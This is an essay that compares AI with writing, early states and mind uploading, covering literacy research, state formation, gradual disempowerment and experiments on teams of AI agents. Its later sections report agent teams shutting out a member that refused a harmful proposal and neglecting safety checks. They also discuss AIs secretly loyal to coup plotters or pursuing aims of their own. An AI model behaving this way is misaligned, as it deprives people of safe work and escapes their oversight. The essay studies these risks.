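Law existed before writing, as Iceland's assembly shows, but a written law has a wording that nobody can quietly change. The best-known early example is the code that King Hammurabi of Babylon had carved in stone in about 1750 BCE. Its practical effect is less certain, because few Babylonians could read it and the surviving court records hardly ever cite it.

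Readers can also criticise a text more easily than listeners can criticise a speech, because they can go back and compare passages. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody says that writing freed people from having to memorise everything and encouraged criticism and commentary. He adds that it also encouraged orthodoxy, since believers could defend the exact words of a book.

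### The claim that writing changed thought

Goody and Watt also suggested, more boldly, that the alphabet, which came into wide use in Athens in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, helped people separate history from myth and develop formal logic. The classicist Eric Havelock believed the alphabet gave the Greeks a new capacity for abstract analysis, which he also saw in their theory that matter consists of atoms.

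The Jesuit scholar Walter Ong described writing as a technology that "restructures thought" in the title of Ong (1986). He had argued in an earlier book, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Orality and Literacy*, that many familiar features of literature, philosophy and science do not come naturally to human beings and exist only because of writing.

Goody said from the beginning that the effects of literacy depended on the society, and that trade and a fairly decentralised social order had helped the alphabet to spread in Greece. Cole and Cole (2006), in *Rethinking the Goody Myth*, complain that both his admirers and his critics treat him as believing that literacy transforms a society by itself.

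The psychological evidence came mostly from children. In the 1960s Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to group pictures and objects. Those who went to school were more likely to switch between principles, for example from colour to shape, and found it easier to explain their choices. She took this as a sign of abstract thinking, which she linked to written language. But the children who could read had also spent years in a classroom, so the effect might have come from something else they learned there.

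### The Vai script

Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, found a way to separate literacy from schooling by studying the Vai, a mostly Muslim people on the coast of Liberia. The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier, in which each character stands for a syllable. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read it, and they learned it without schools or professional teachers, usually from a friend or relative.

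Others could read Arabic, mainly for the Qur'an, and about 6 per cent had learned to read English at school, according to *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's laboratory, LCHC. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who could read but had not been to school with those who had been to school and those who could not read.

Scribner and Cole began with a survey of more than 700 adults, using sorting and reasoning tasks like those in the earlier research. If literacy itself produced abstract thought, readers of the Vai script should have done better than people who could not read. They did not, although people who had been to school did. Scribner and Cole then tested whether reading makes people more aware of how language works. Knowing the script had small effects on some tasks and none on others, and people who did well on one of these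 tasks were no more likely to do well on the rest.

At that point Scribner and Cole changed their approach and watched how the Vai used writing. Men who knew the script sent and received between one and forty letters a month, often by taxi. They also recorded funeral gifts, which the family would have to repay, and kept business accounts. Scribner and Cole then designed new tasks that required the same skills.

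One task used a board game in which two players race counters across coloured stripes. Each person learned the game, then explained it to someone who could not see it, first face to face and then in a dictated letter. Letter writers usually began by saying what kind of game it was, much as Vai letters open with a statement of their purpose.

Scribner and Cole based another task on how people read the Vai script. The script has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, which changes the meaning of Vai words, so readers say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. For the task, Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken into words or into syllables and asked people what the sentences meant.

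| Task | How readers of the Vai script did |
|---|---|
| Sorting objects and explaining the groups | No better than non-readers |
| Drawing conclusions from stated premises | No better than non-readers |
| Explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence | Somewhat better |
| Explaining the board game | Far better, in speech as well as in the letter |
| Understanding sentences broken into words | No better |
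| Understanding sentences broken into syllables | Experienced readers did better than everyone else |
| Combining the names of pictured objects into a new word | Better, though non-readers were right about half the time |

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy does affect the mind, but through practice at particular things. Some non-readers scored highly on every task.

The men had chosen to learn the script, so they may already have been better at explaining things. That would not easily account for the pattern of results, because generally abler people should have done better at sorting and reasoning too. A follower of Havelock could fairly object that the Vai script is not an alphabet, but this defends only Havelock's own theory, not the broader claim that literacy as such produces abstract thought.

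The study's most important limit is that the Vai used writing for few purposes. They had no printed books in their script and no occupations that required it. Scribner and Cole warned against confusing literacy's effects on a person with its effects over history. A society that stores its mathematics in libraries can build on it for centuries, even if learning to read makes nobody more logical. Scribner and Cole also expected wider effects where people used writing for more varied and complex tasks.

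The study counts against one explanation of how writing changed the world. Psychologists had credited literacy with effects that, among the Vai, came with schooling. Scribner and Cole's explanation was that school gives people a lot of practice in treating each problem as an example of a general type. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. If companies that adopt it also retrain their staff and reorganise their work, anyone who simply compares them with other companies will credit AI with the effects of all three changes.

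### An empire on knotted cords

The Inca ran the largest empire in the Americas before Columbus using khipu, sets of knotted cords, instead of writing on clay or paper. More than 1,000 khipu survive, according to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS. On the accounting khipu, the type and position of the knots represent numbers in base ten. The state also grouped households in decimal units of up to 10,000, and the Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino's *Quipu* (2003) explains that officials at every level kept up-to-date cords for the taxpayers in their charge.

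Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine used a computer to compare 21 khipu from Puruchuco, an administrative centre near modern Lima. Scientific American reports that they found three levels of authority, and that the totals from cords at one level reappeared on cords at the next. At another site, Inkawasi, archaeologists found pairs of khipu with the same or similar figures. Dumbarton Oaks, a research institute, quotes Urton's suggestion that these worked somewhat like double-entry bookkeeping.

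Spanish chroniclers implied that only high-ranking male officials made khipu. *Stable isotope evidence for the participation of commoners in Inka Khipu production* (2025) casts doubt on this. Makers sometimes "signed" a khipu with their own hair, and the chemistry of the hair on one khipu matches the diet of a low-ranking commoner. A single khipu can't show how widespread the skill was.

The Inca evidence suggests that a large empire needs lasting records that officials can add up and check at a distance, but that the records do not have to represent speech. The first tablets at Uruk did not represent speech either. Discover reports that colonial documents describe khipu recording laws, rituals and history, but nobody can yet read one as a narrative. It is therefore unclear whether khipu could do everything else that writing does, such as fix a law's exact wording or let a reader analyse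 an argument.

### Large models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups AI with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into a single number, and official categories summarise a population in a similar way. Both leave out most of the detail but let very large numbers of people coordinate. Farrell and colleagues think a large model does the same for the text and pictures people have produced. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

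In their view, AI can still be important, as print, markets and bureaucracies were. Those were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and people had to work hard to build the institutions that tempered their effects, such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance. But they deny that large models are intelligent agents. People explore the world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals, whereas a model, they argue, has no conception of truth or falsity. They accept that a machine might one day do what people do, but in early 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from doing so.

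One of the four, Cosma Shalizi (2025), wrote on his website that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell describe AI as "another stage in the Long Industrial Revolution". If they are right, AI could change a great deal without beginning a new era.

The physicist Xiao-Liang Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, sees a sharper break between AI and earlier information technology, which stored and moved knowledge but still needed people to interpret it. AI can do some of the interpreting. Qi also thinks AI makes know-how copyable. A scientific paper usually leaves out the failed attempts behind its result and the judgement needed to tell an error from a discovery. Students pick these up slowly by working with someone experienced. If a model acquired the same judgement, any number of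 laboratories could use it at once. Qi ranks AI with the origins of life and language, and treats writing as only part of the change that language began.

Qi's argument about know-how is mostly a forecast. Models learn largely from written records, which by his own account leave out much of what experienced researchers know. He expects AI systems to learn the rest by taking part in research. By 2026 there was much better evidence on whether AI could produce new knowledge.

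### A proof from November 2026

Quantum computers can answer some questions after reading exponentially fewer pieces of the input than an ordinary computer needs. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that savings this large depend on some special structure in the input. In early November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved their conjecture. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, says that Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has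 certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

"Information retrieval" is a poor description of this, because nobody had a proof to retrieve. The system may have combined known methods, but human mathematicians do that too. The result also differs from earlier proofs by computer, because in 2026 the system found the argument. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, they worked out what needed checking and their computer went through the cases.

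Farrell and colleagues could rightly reply that markets also produce new information, since no trader knows the price of wheat until people trade. But that price depends on what the traders know and want at that moment, while the proof established a result that no mathematician had managed to prove and that did not follow from anyone's preferences.

Much of their account still holds. People had posed the conjecture and built the mathematics around it, and others had written the program that checked the proof. Even if a language model has no conception of truth, it can find true statements that nobody knew when it works with a reliable checker. Few fields have a checker as good as Lean. In medicine or history, new ideas have to be tested in trials or argued over using evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues found AI much weaker at open-ended work of this kind.

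AI has a stronger claim than the telegraph had to be a new way of storing and passing on information. A library can hold all the mathematics needed to prove a conjecture, but someone still has to read the books and work out the proof. An AI system can now do some of that work itself. This is a difference in kind from writing, though so far the evidence is clearest where other machines can check the answers.

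### Whether the slow spread of writing matters

Writing spread very slowly. According to Damerow, it appeared in Mesopotamia and Egypt by about 3000 BCE, in Syria and the Indus valley in the second half of the third millennium BCE, and on Crete around 2000 BCE. The oldest known Chinese writing comes from the end of the second millennium BCE, and he dates the first Mesoamerican writing to the first millennium BCE. Some of these scripts may have been invented independently, in which case the gaps between them do not measure how fast writing spread.

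People who expect AI to change the world quickly can say that these dates are irrelevant, because each new reader had to train, sometimes for many years. Goody (1968), in *Literacy in Traditional Societies*, says that a reader of Chinese needs at least 3,000 characters to be reasonably literate and about twenty years to become fully proficient. Users of an AI system need no such training, since they can ask for what they want in ordinary language, and the system's owner can copy it in moments.

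That is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than cuneiform did, but difficulty of learning was not the only thing that slowed writing down. The Vai could learn their script from a friend, without school, yet after about 150 years most Vai men still couldn't read it. The script was useful for letters and funeral accounts, but a village needed only a few people who could write them. In Mesopotamia, administrators had a working system of writing for about seven centuries before scribes could record ordinary speech with it.

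Delays like these occurred because people needed time to find uses for writing and to build schools and offices around it. AI could face similar delays even if everyone had access to it tomorrow, though the examples of Uruk and the Vai don't show whether they would last five years or fifty. The delays would probably be shortest in fields such as mathematics, where a researcher can check a new proof by computer and start using it the same day.

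## States and AI as ways of organising people

The scribes of Uruk kept accounts for officials who collected and redistributed grain. Those officials had to make strangers obey them. In a village of a few hundred people, by contrast, everyone knows who owes what to whom, and relatives can settle most quarrels. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* counts the move from such small groups to huge anonymous societies among the biggest changes in human history.

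States made it possible to rule strangers. They tax farmers to feed soldiers and officials who grow no food. A paid army can stay under arms all year, whereas a chief who calls up his neighbours to fight has to let them go home for the harvest. Officials carry out orders in places the ruler never visits, and when one dies, another takes over the post. According to Turchin's *The Great Holocene Transformation*, 99.9 per cent of people now live in societies organised as states.

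AI might one day give rulers these powers without soldiers, officials or taxpayers. How big a change that would be depends on why states formed and how much they have relied on the people they ruled.

### Surplus, enclosed land, grain and canals

Childe thought that states grew out of surplus food. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro objected in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that farmers do not produce a surplus just because they can. Nearly all the peoples of Amazonia farmed, yet they grew no surplus until European settlers wanted to buy food. Several tribes then raised far more manioc than they needed. If a surplus appears only when somebody demands it, it may be a result of the state as much as a cause.

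Carneiro's explanation begins with wars over farmland. In open country the losers could move away, but in a valley surrounded by desert or mountains they had nowhere to go, so they submitted to the winners. *Answers to Critiques* gives the example of the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, which is ringed by mountains. Three chiefdoms fought there between 700 and 100 BCE, until one united the valley as the Zapotec state.

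David Schönholzer and Pieter François tested this idea by comparing how much food each patch of land could produce with the average for the land around it. The more productive a patch was than its surroundings, the more people lost by leaving. *The Origins of States*, a summary of their work, reports a strong link between enclosed land and early states. Societies on enclosed land also cooperated more before they had states: 76 per cent of them had public works such as irrigation or food stores, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. The findings give less support to Carneiro's account of how enclosure worked. Public works came before the state in every region where states formed early, but in Egypt and on the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, signs of organised war appear only afterwards. *Early State Formation* rejects his theory altogether and holds that early states arose only where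 wild food was unusually plentiful.

The political scientist James Scott stressed the role of easily taxed crops in the rise of early states. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he asks why no early state lived on lentils, potatoes or cassava. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at about the same time, so a tax collector can see the crop, estimate its size and carry off a share. A cassava farmer can leave the roots in the ground until the collector has gone. In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson write that Scott regarded the first states as, in effect, protection rackets.

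*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) places 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and uses a statistical model to estimate when each branch gained or lost grain farming, taxes, writing and states. Grain farming most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Writing more often appeared in societies that already raised taxes, which fits the tablets from Uruk. Intensive farming, with irrigation and fertiliser, was as likely to follow the state as to precede it, which supports Carneiro's doubts about surplus. Opie and Atkinson warn that some of these results rest on small samples and that any causal reading depends on the assumptions of their model. *The Origins of States* also cautions that the link between cereals and states may be a by-product of enclosed land.

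Scott and Carneiro both describe rulers who took what they wanted, but people may also have accepted rulers for what they provided. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, tested this in southern Iraq, where rivers sometimes changed course. When a river moved away, the land became useless until people dug a shared canal. A ruler interested only in plunder would have had less to take there, while farmers had more need of someone to organise the digging. They found that such places later formed states, built canals and paid tribute. This is good evidence for cooperation in one important region, but Heldring (2025), in *The Origins of Government and the State*, describes the dispute between the two views as unresolved.

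### War and the growth of empires

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), by Turchin and his colleagues, used Seshat to test 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best combination paired more productive farming with new military technology, above all the iron weapons and cavalry of the first millennium BCE. According to UCLA Anderson Review, military technology had the strongest effect, and the analysis did not support the explanations that involved neither war nor farming.

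*The Great Holocene Transformation* builds on this test. Its data cover 800 societies, according to a review in *Nature*. Turchin argues that competition between societies, mostly through war, favoured those whose institutions let large numbers of people cooperate. He acknowledges that the theory is still controversial.

One weakness is that the researchers could not measure war directly. The Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time* explains that they used the range and sophistication of a polity's military technology to estimate how much conflict it faced. A large, rich polity can afford more kinds of weapon, so the measure may partly reflect wealth.

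Iron weapons and cavalry spread some two thousand years after the first states appeared, so they cannot explain how those states began, though they can help explain why some later states grew into empires. This makes Turchin's result easier to reconcile with the findings of Opie and Atkinson and of Allen and colleagues, who studied earlier steps.

The historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, is sympathetic to Turchin's project but says he is not judging the substance of the book. His main complaint is that historians ignore such work. For several of Turchin's books, he checked the 20 most recent publications citing each and found hardly any by historians. The theory has therefore had little criticism from the people who know the individual cases best. Scheidel mentions that the Inca fit the theory badly because they built an enormous empire without iron weapons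 or cavalry. He says Turchin's reference to llamas does little to explain this.

These theories differ on whether early rulers robbed their subjects or served them, but on every account rulers needed people. A conqueror gained little from an empty valley, and it took labour to grow grain and dig canals.

### What rulers need from people

Later states had the same need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need may have done more than elections to make governments look after people. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and labour. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army may have to extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues think even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring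 about democracy by educating their people.

Dictators also need people who will carry out their orders. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but commandos refused their order to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could weaken this dependence:

- If AI systems produce most of the output, the state can live on taxes from their profits and has less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive.
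- If machines do the work of soldiers and police, nobody in the ranks can refuse an order, and better surveillance lets the government stop a protest before it grows.
- If AI systems draft and interpret the law, it may become too complicated for people to use or challenge.

People could lose influence over states and companies without anyone planning it. Countries that keep human officers and administrators may fall behind those that automate, and companies that insist on human decisions may lose to competitors that don't. People could keep voting, and might even grow richer, while their votes had less and less effect. In the worst case, they could no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

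The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments tend to be less answerable to their people. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that developed while a state needed its citizens can survive when it needs them less. But Norway has never stopped taxing its citizens and still relies on them as soldiers and officials, and no state has yet stopped needing its citizens in all these ways at once.

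A seizure of power could remove people's influence much faster. *AI-enabled coups* argues that a small group could use AI to take over a country, because the group would no longer have to win over thousands of soldiers and civil servants. In Moscow in 1991, commandos refused to act for the coup plotters, who would have had a better chance with forces that could not refuse. The danger is greatest if AI systems are loyal to particular leaders, openly or in secret, or if only a few people can use the most capable systems.

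A commenter on that argument objected that the plotters would have to trust the AI, because they could not easily use people to control it while using it to overpower people. They would swap dependence on many human supporters for dependence on a system that might have aims of its own. This makes a coup riskier for the plotters, but it gives everyone else little reassurance.

### Whether people would let it happen

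In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In the version by Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, and hardly anything counteracts this. Jedlička thinks this treats technology as a force that develops by its own logic while society merely adjusts. Borrowing a metaphor from a historian of war, he says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

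Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose their jobs or political influence may organise long before it happens. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and could happen before such AI exists.

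Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion. This might slow resistance, but it is no reason to expect hardly any.

Much of people's power comes from being needed, so resistance would have its best chance early, while governments and employers still relied on them. A general strike works by stopping production, and it would stop very little in an economy that ran on AI labour. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect early conflict, but he does not show that people would win it, and he concedes that it could be severe.

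### An army of copies

Human officials and soldiers take bribes, avoid work and change sides, so rulers have always spent much of their effort controlling them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggested that copied minds could remove this problem. He extended the argument from brain emulations to intelligent software in general in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

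His method has three steps:

1. Test one mind thoroughly, using staged situations and direct inspection of its software, until its loyalties are clear.
2. Save it in that state and make as many copies as the army, police and civil service need.
3. Let each copy work for a short time, then replace it with a fresh one, so that none has time to develop different loyalties.

Shulman calls a group of copies who willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism. It could assign a copy to watch each resident of a country. It might also accept a war in which it lost 90 per cent of its members, since it could replace them. He notes that such a group could defend a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny. Two states that distrusted each other could also use copies to enforce a treaty. Inspectors from both sides would work together, report any violation, and then return to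 an earlier saved state so that they carried home no other secrets.

Hanson replied on his blog Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. Organisms, companies and nations have all gained from shared loyalty, but it has been much stronger in small groups than in large ones. Keeping every copy the same also sacrifices skill. Resetting a copy that has spent years on tax law erases the expertise it gained, and a single generalist version will be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thinks that contracts, property and trade would provide most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. He grants that copies trained for the same job would cooperate a little better than people do.

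### What teams of agents have done

By 2026, researchers could test part of this disagreement on AI agents. In many of their experiments, all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business and software tasks to teams of AI agents and to single agents. On average the teams did better on the business goals, but they followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. Sometimes an agent in a consulting team refused to help with a harmful proposal, and the other agents stopped emailing it and carried on without it. Kulveit and colleagues see the official who refuses an order as a check on power, but a refusal does little if the remaining agents can work around it.

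Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which target to miss. Each team had a project manager and eight coders.

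With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

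On the sepsis task, much of the trouble was that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Coders kept to their own parts, so teams were less likely to test the finished version, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work.

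This supports Hanson, since the agents were copies of one model with a common goal and still coordinated badly. But the study covers only Anthropic's models and does not test Shulman's full method, which would select copies for loyalty to the group.

Agents that represent different people face a harder problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single agent serving all the users, when they had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With Opus 5 and a shared computing budget, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result and the team achieved 30 per cent. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

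Here too, better organisation made a large difference. In the clinic, three more instructions on booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. With the computing budget, adding a team leader improved results at every size. Human bureaucracies also use a person with authority and a set of written rules, so copying a mind does not seem to remove the need for them.

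Being identical can even be a handicap. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could send requests to two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine reason alike and choose the larger service, they finish six jobs and leave the other service idle. If each chooses at random with the best odds, they finish 7.4 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different random number helped more than giving the whole group the same one, because different numbers led the agents to different choices, whereas people differ without such help.

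Large teams of agents can still work. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The experiments suggest that copies need organising, as people do, though a good arrangement of copies is much easier to reproduce than a human one. A government that discovers how to run one honest tax office still has to recruit and train staff for the next, but it could copy an office of AI agents along with its rules.

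### A stronger state or a new kind of organisation

A state with AI soldiers and officials would still raise revenue, command force and rule a territory. As long as it also needed people, it would be a stronger version of a familiar kind of organisation. Writing, railways and the telegraph all helped governments know more and act at greater distances, and historians call the governments that used them states.

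The change would be deeper if rulers stopped needing people. The test of limits counts only limits on population or production, so it excludes rulers' need for loyal soldiers, which limits their power, but includes their need for taxpayers, which comes from the economy's dependence on human labour. AI that ended the economy's dependence on human labour would probably end most of the rulers' dependence on people too. Offices and ministries might look the same, but for the first time in five thousand years a government could let its people become poor, ill or few without weakening itself.

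Whether AI would add a new kind of actor depends on who sets its aims. Copies that only carry out a ruler's orders are instruments of the state, however many there are. A group of copies that pursued its own aims and made agreements with governments would be a new kind of actor rather than a state. The teams in these experiments worked on tasks that people had set, and the most reliable fixes came from people redesigning the teams. Such teams are closer to a way of strengthening the state than to a new kind of organisation, and the state would still need people to build the chips, run the power stations and decide what the agents are for.

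## What mind uploading would add

The loyal copies in Shulman's argument could be almost any kind of software, whereas mind uploading would copy particular people, who would remember a childhood, know a trade and have relatives. Hanson and Karnofsky have thought harder than most about what a society of copyable workers would be like, and AI agents already have some of the features their conclusions depend on.

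### Translating a brain line by line

Hanson first made his case in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine Extropy (1994). Making an upload would take three steps:

1. *Scan.* Take a brain apart and record its small units (such as brain cells and the synapses that connect them), the state each unit is in, and which units connect to which.
2. *Interpret.* Work out how each kind of unit responds to the signals it receives, and use this to turn the scan into a model.
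3. *Run.* Run the model on a computer, and give it some way to sense and act.

None of these steps requires a theory of how the mind works. Hanson compares uploading to porting software. A programmer who knows the language of an old program can translate it line by line for a new machine without understanding what the program as a whole does. If every unit in the model responds as the original did, the model should talk and work like the person. In 1994 Hanson thought human-level AI might be so hard to design from scratch that uploads would arrive first.

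The assumption is weaker than it sounds, because someone still has to find out which details of a brain cell matter and which a model can leave out. Similarly, a programmer moving software to a new machine has to know the old machine's language. Hanson expects a good enough model to exist, since brains keep working despite small disturbances, but he concedes it may be hard to find.

### A lawyer who copies herself

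Hanson's economic argument starts with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages were high enough, the copy could even borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Other uploads might refuse, but that would make little difference, because a few willing ones could make any number of copies.

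The following figures are invented. A thousand human lawyers each earn $60,000 a year. An upload costs $10,000 a year to run, including repayments on its hardware. One upload will copy herself as long as the copy can earn enough to cover that cost. Wages halve each time the number of lawyers quadruples.

| Lawyers | Wage | Left after an upload's running cost | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $60 million |
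| 4,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $120 million |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $180 million |
| 16,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $240 million |
| 36,000 | $10,000 | Nothing | $360 million |

Copying stops at 36,000 lawyers, nearly all of them copies of one woman. Total wages are six times higher, but each lawyer earns only $10,000 a year, a sixth as much as before, and humans who cannot live on that have left the trade. Cheaper hardware would not make the copies richer for long. If the running cost fell to $5,000, copying would continue until there were 144,000 lawyers earning $5,000 each. As in Malthus's trap, population growth pushes income back down to subsistence, but this population can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

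Hanson expects total wealth to rise, so he does not conclude that humans would starve. People who owned shares or land, or had lent money to uploads, could stop working and still get richer, but people with only their labour to sell would be in trouble. He suggests taxing uploads and paying the proceeds to those who lose out, though he admits that governments have often failed to arrange such bargains.

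### Fast minds and few originals

Hanson extended the scenario to a whole society in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems", short for emulations. An em could run faster on more hardware, and he expects the cost to rise in proportion to the speed. His typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. The economy might double every month. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but it would seem like millennia to its inhabitants.

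Most uploads would be copies of about a thousand people. Today only one firm can employ the country's best lawyer, but with uploads every firm could. Training also favours copying a few people, because one upload could spend ten years learning a trade and each later copy would start with the skill. In 1994 Hanson thought a few dozen early uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

Copying would also select for certain values. Uploads who accept low wages, hard work and frequent copying would soon outnumber those who don't. Selection changes human values slowly because a generation takes decades, but an upload could have many generations of copies in a year. A copy might work for a few hours and then end, which uploads would come to regard as little worse than forgetting a party. Hanson predicts that people in the next era will hold attitudes we would find strange, and this selection could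 produce them.

### Karnofsky's digital people

In *The Duplicator*, published on Cold Takes in 2021, Karnofsky imagined a machine that instantly copies people. Copies of the best researchers could work on many problems at once, which would restart the loop between people and ideas. In a companion essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he argued that people who existed as software would change the world more than the machine would.

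Digital people, such as uploaded minds, would make social science far more powerful. Someone deciding between two careers could have an identical copy try each and compare the results. Digital people could also live in surroundings that software controls completely. That control could eliminate disease and violence, or it could let a ruler restore the whole society to an earlier state whenever its members began to change it. Karnofsky saw this as a route to lock-in that no human dictator has had, since human dictators die and their subjects can surprise them.

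Electricity changed what people could do, but they still lived one life each, in one body and at one pace. Digital people would change that too, which is a good reason to rank them above an ordinary technology. But the essays are mostly about what would become possible, which is a poor guide to what people would choose or permit. Karnofsky thought the result could be very good or very bad.

### Doubts about the mind and the economics

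A copy might behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. Karnofsky replies by imagining that someone's brain cells are replaced one at a time with devices that send the same signals. The person's behaviour would never change, and it is hard to say which replacement would end their experience. The argument should persuade people who already think that experience depends on the pattern of signals. Someone who thinks it depends on living tissue can answer that experience would fade as the tissue was replaced, even though the person insisted that nothing had changed.

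Hanson's economic argument holds whether or not uploads are conscious, because employers pay for what a worker does. But the moral stakes depend on whether uploads feel anything, and a city of a billion contented uploads could look the same from outside as one of a billion machines that feel nothing.

Uploading also raises a problem of identity. The methods that map brain wiring in detail destroy the brain, so the original would be dead by the time the copy woke up. If two copies woke up, they could not both be the original, since they would be two individuals. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not strict identity, but many people would disagree if their own brain were to be scanned. Again, Hanson's scenario needs only a few volunteers. He suggests that many of the first might be people who had arranged for their bodies to be frozen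 after death.

Some of Hanson's uses of present-day economics are easier to attack than others. The claim that a good's price falls towards its cost when anyone can make more of it is among the most secure in economics. Applying it to uploads assumes that the law lets them borrow and copy themselves freely. A government could license copies, and a family of copies could limit its own numbers to keep wages up, which Hanson allows for. The book's portrait of em cities, politics and romance is much less secure because it combines many separate guesses. If ten independent guesses are each 80 per cent likely to be right, there is only an 11 per cent chance that all of them are.

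The most damaging objection comes from Hanson's own 1994 article, where he wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. If such AI arrives before uploads do, the era might never begin.

### From worm to human

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the science, distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's behaviour, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

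An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of the living brain at work.

| Animal | Neurons (brain cells that carry signals) | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All of it, several times | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
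| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All of it | Most of the brain, but not every cell separately |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre | Up to about a million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, barely checked | Tiny areas, in patients |

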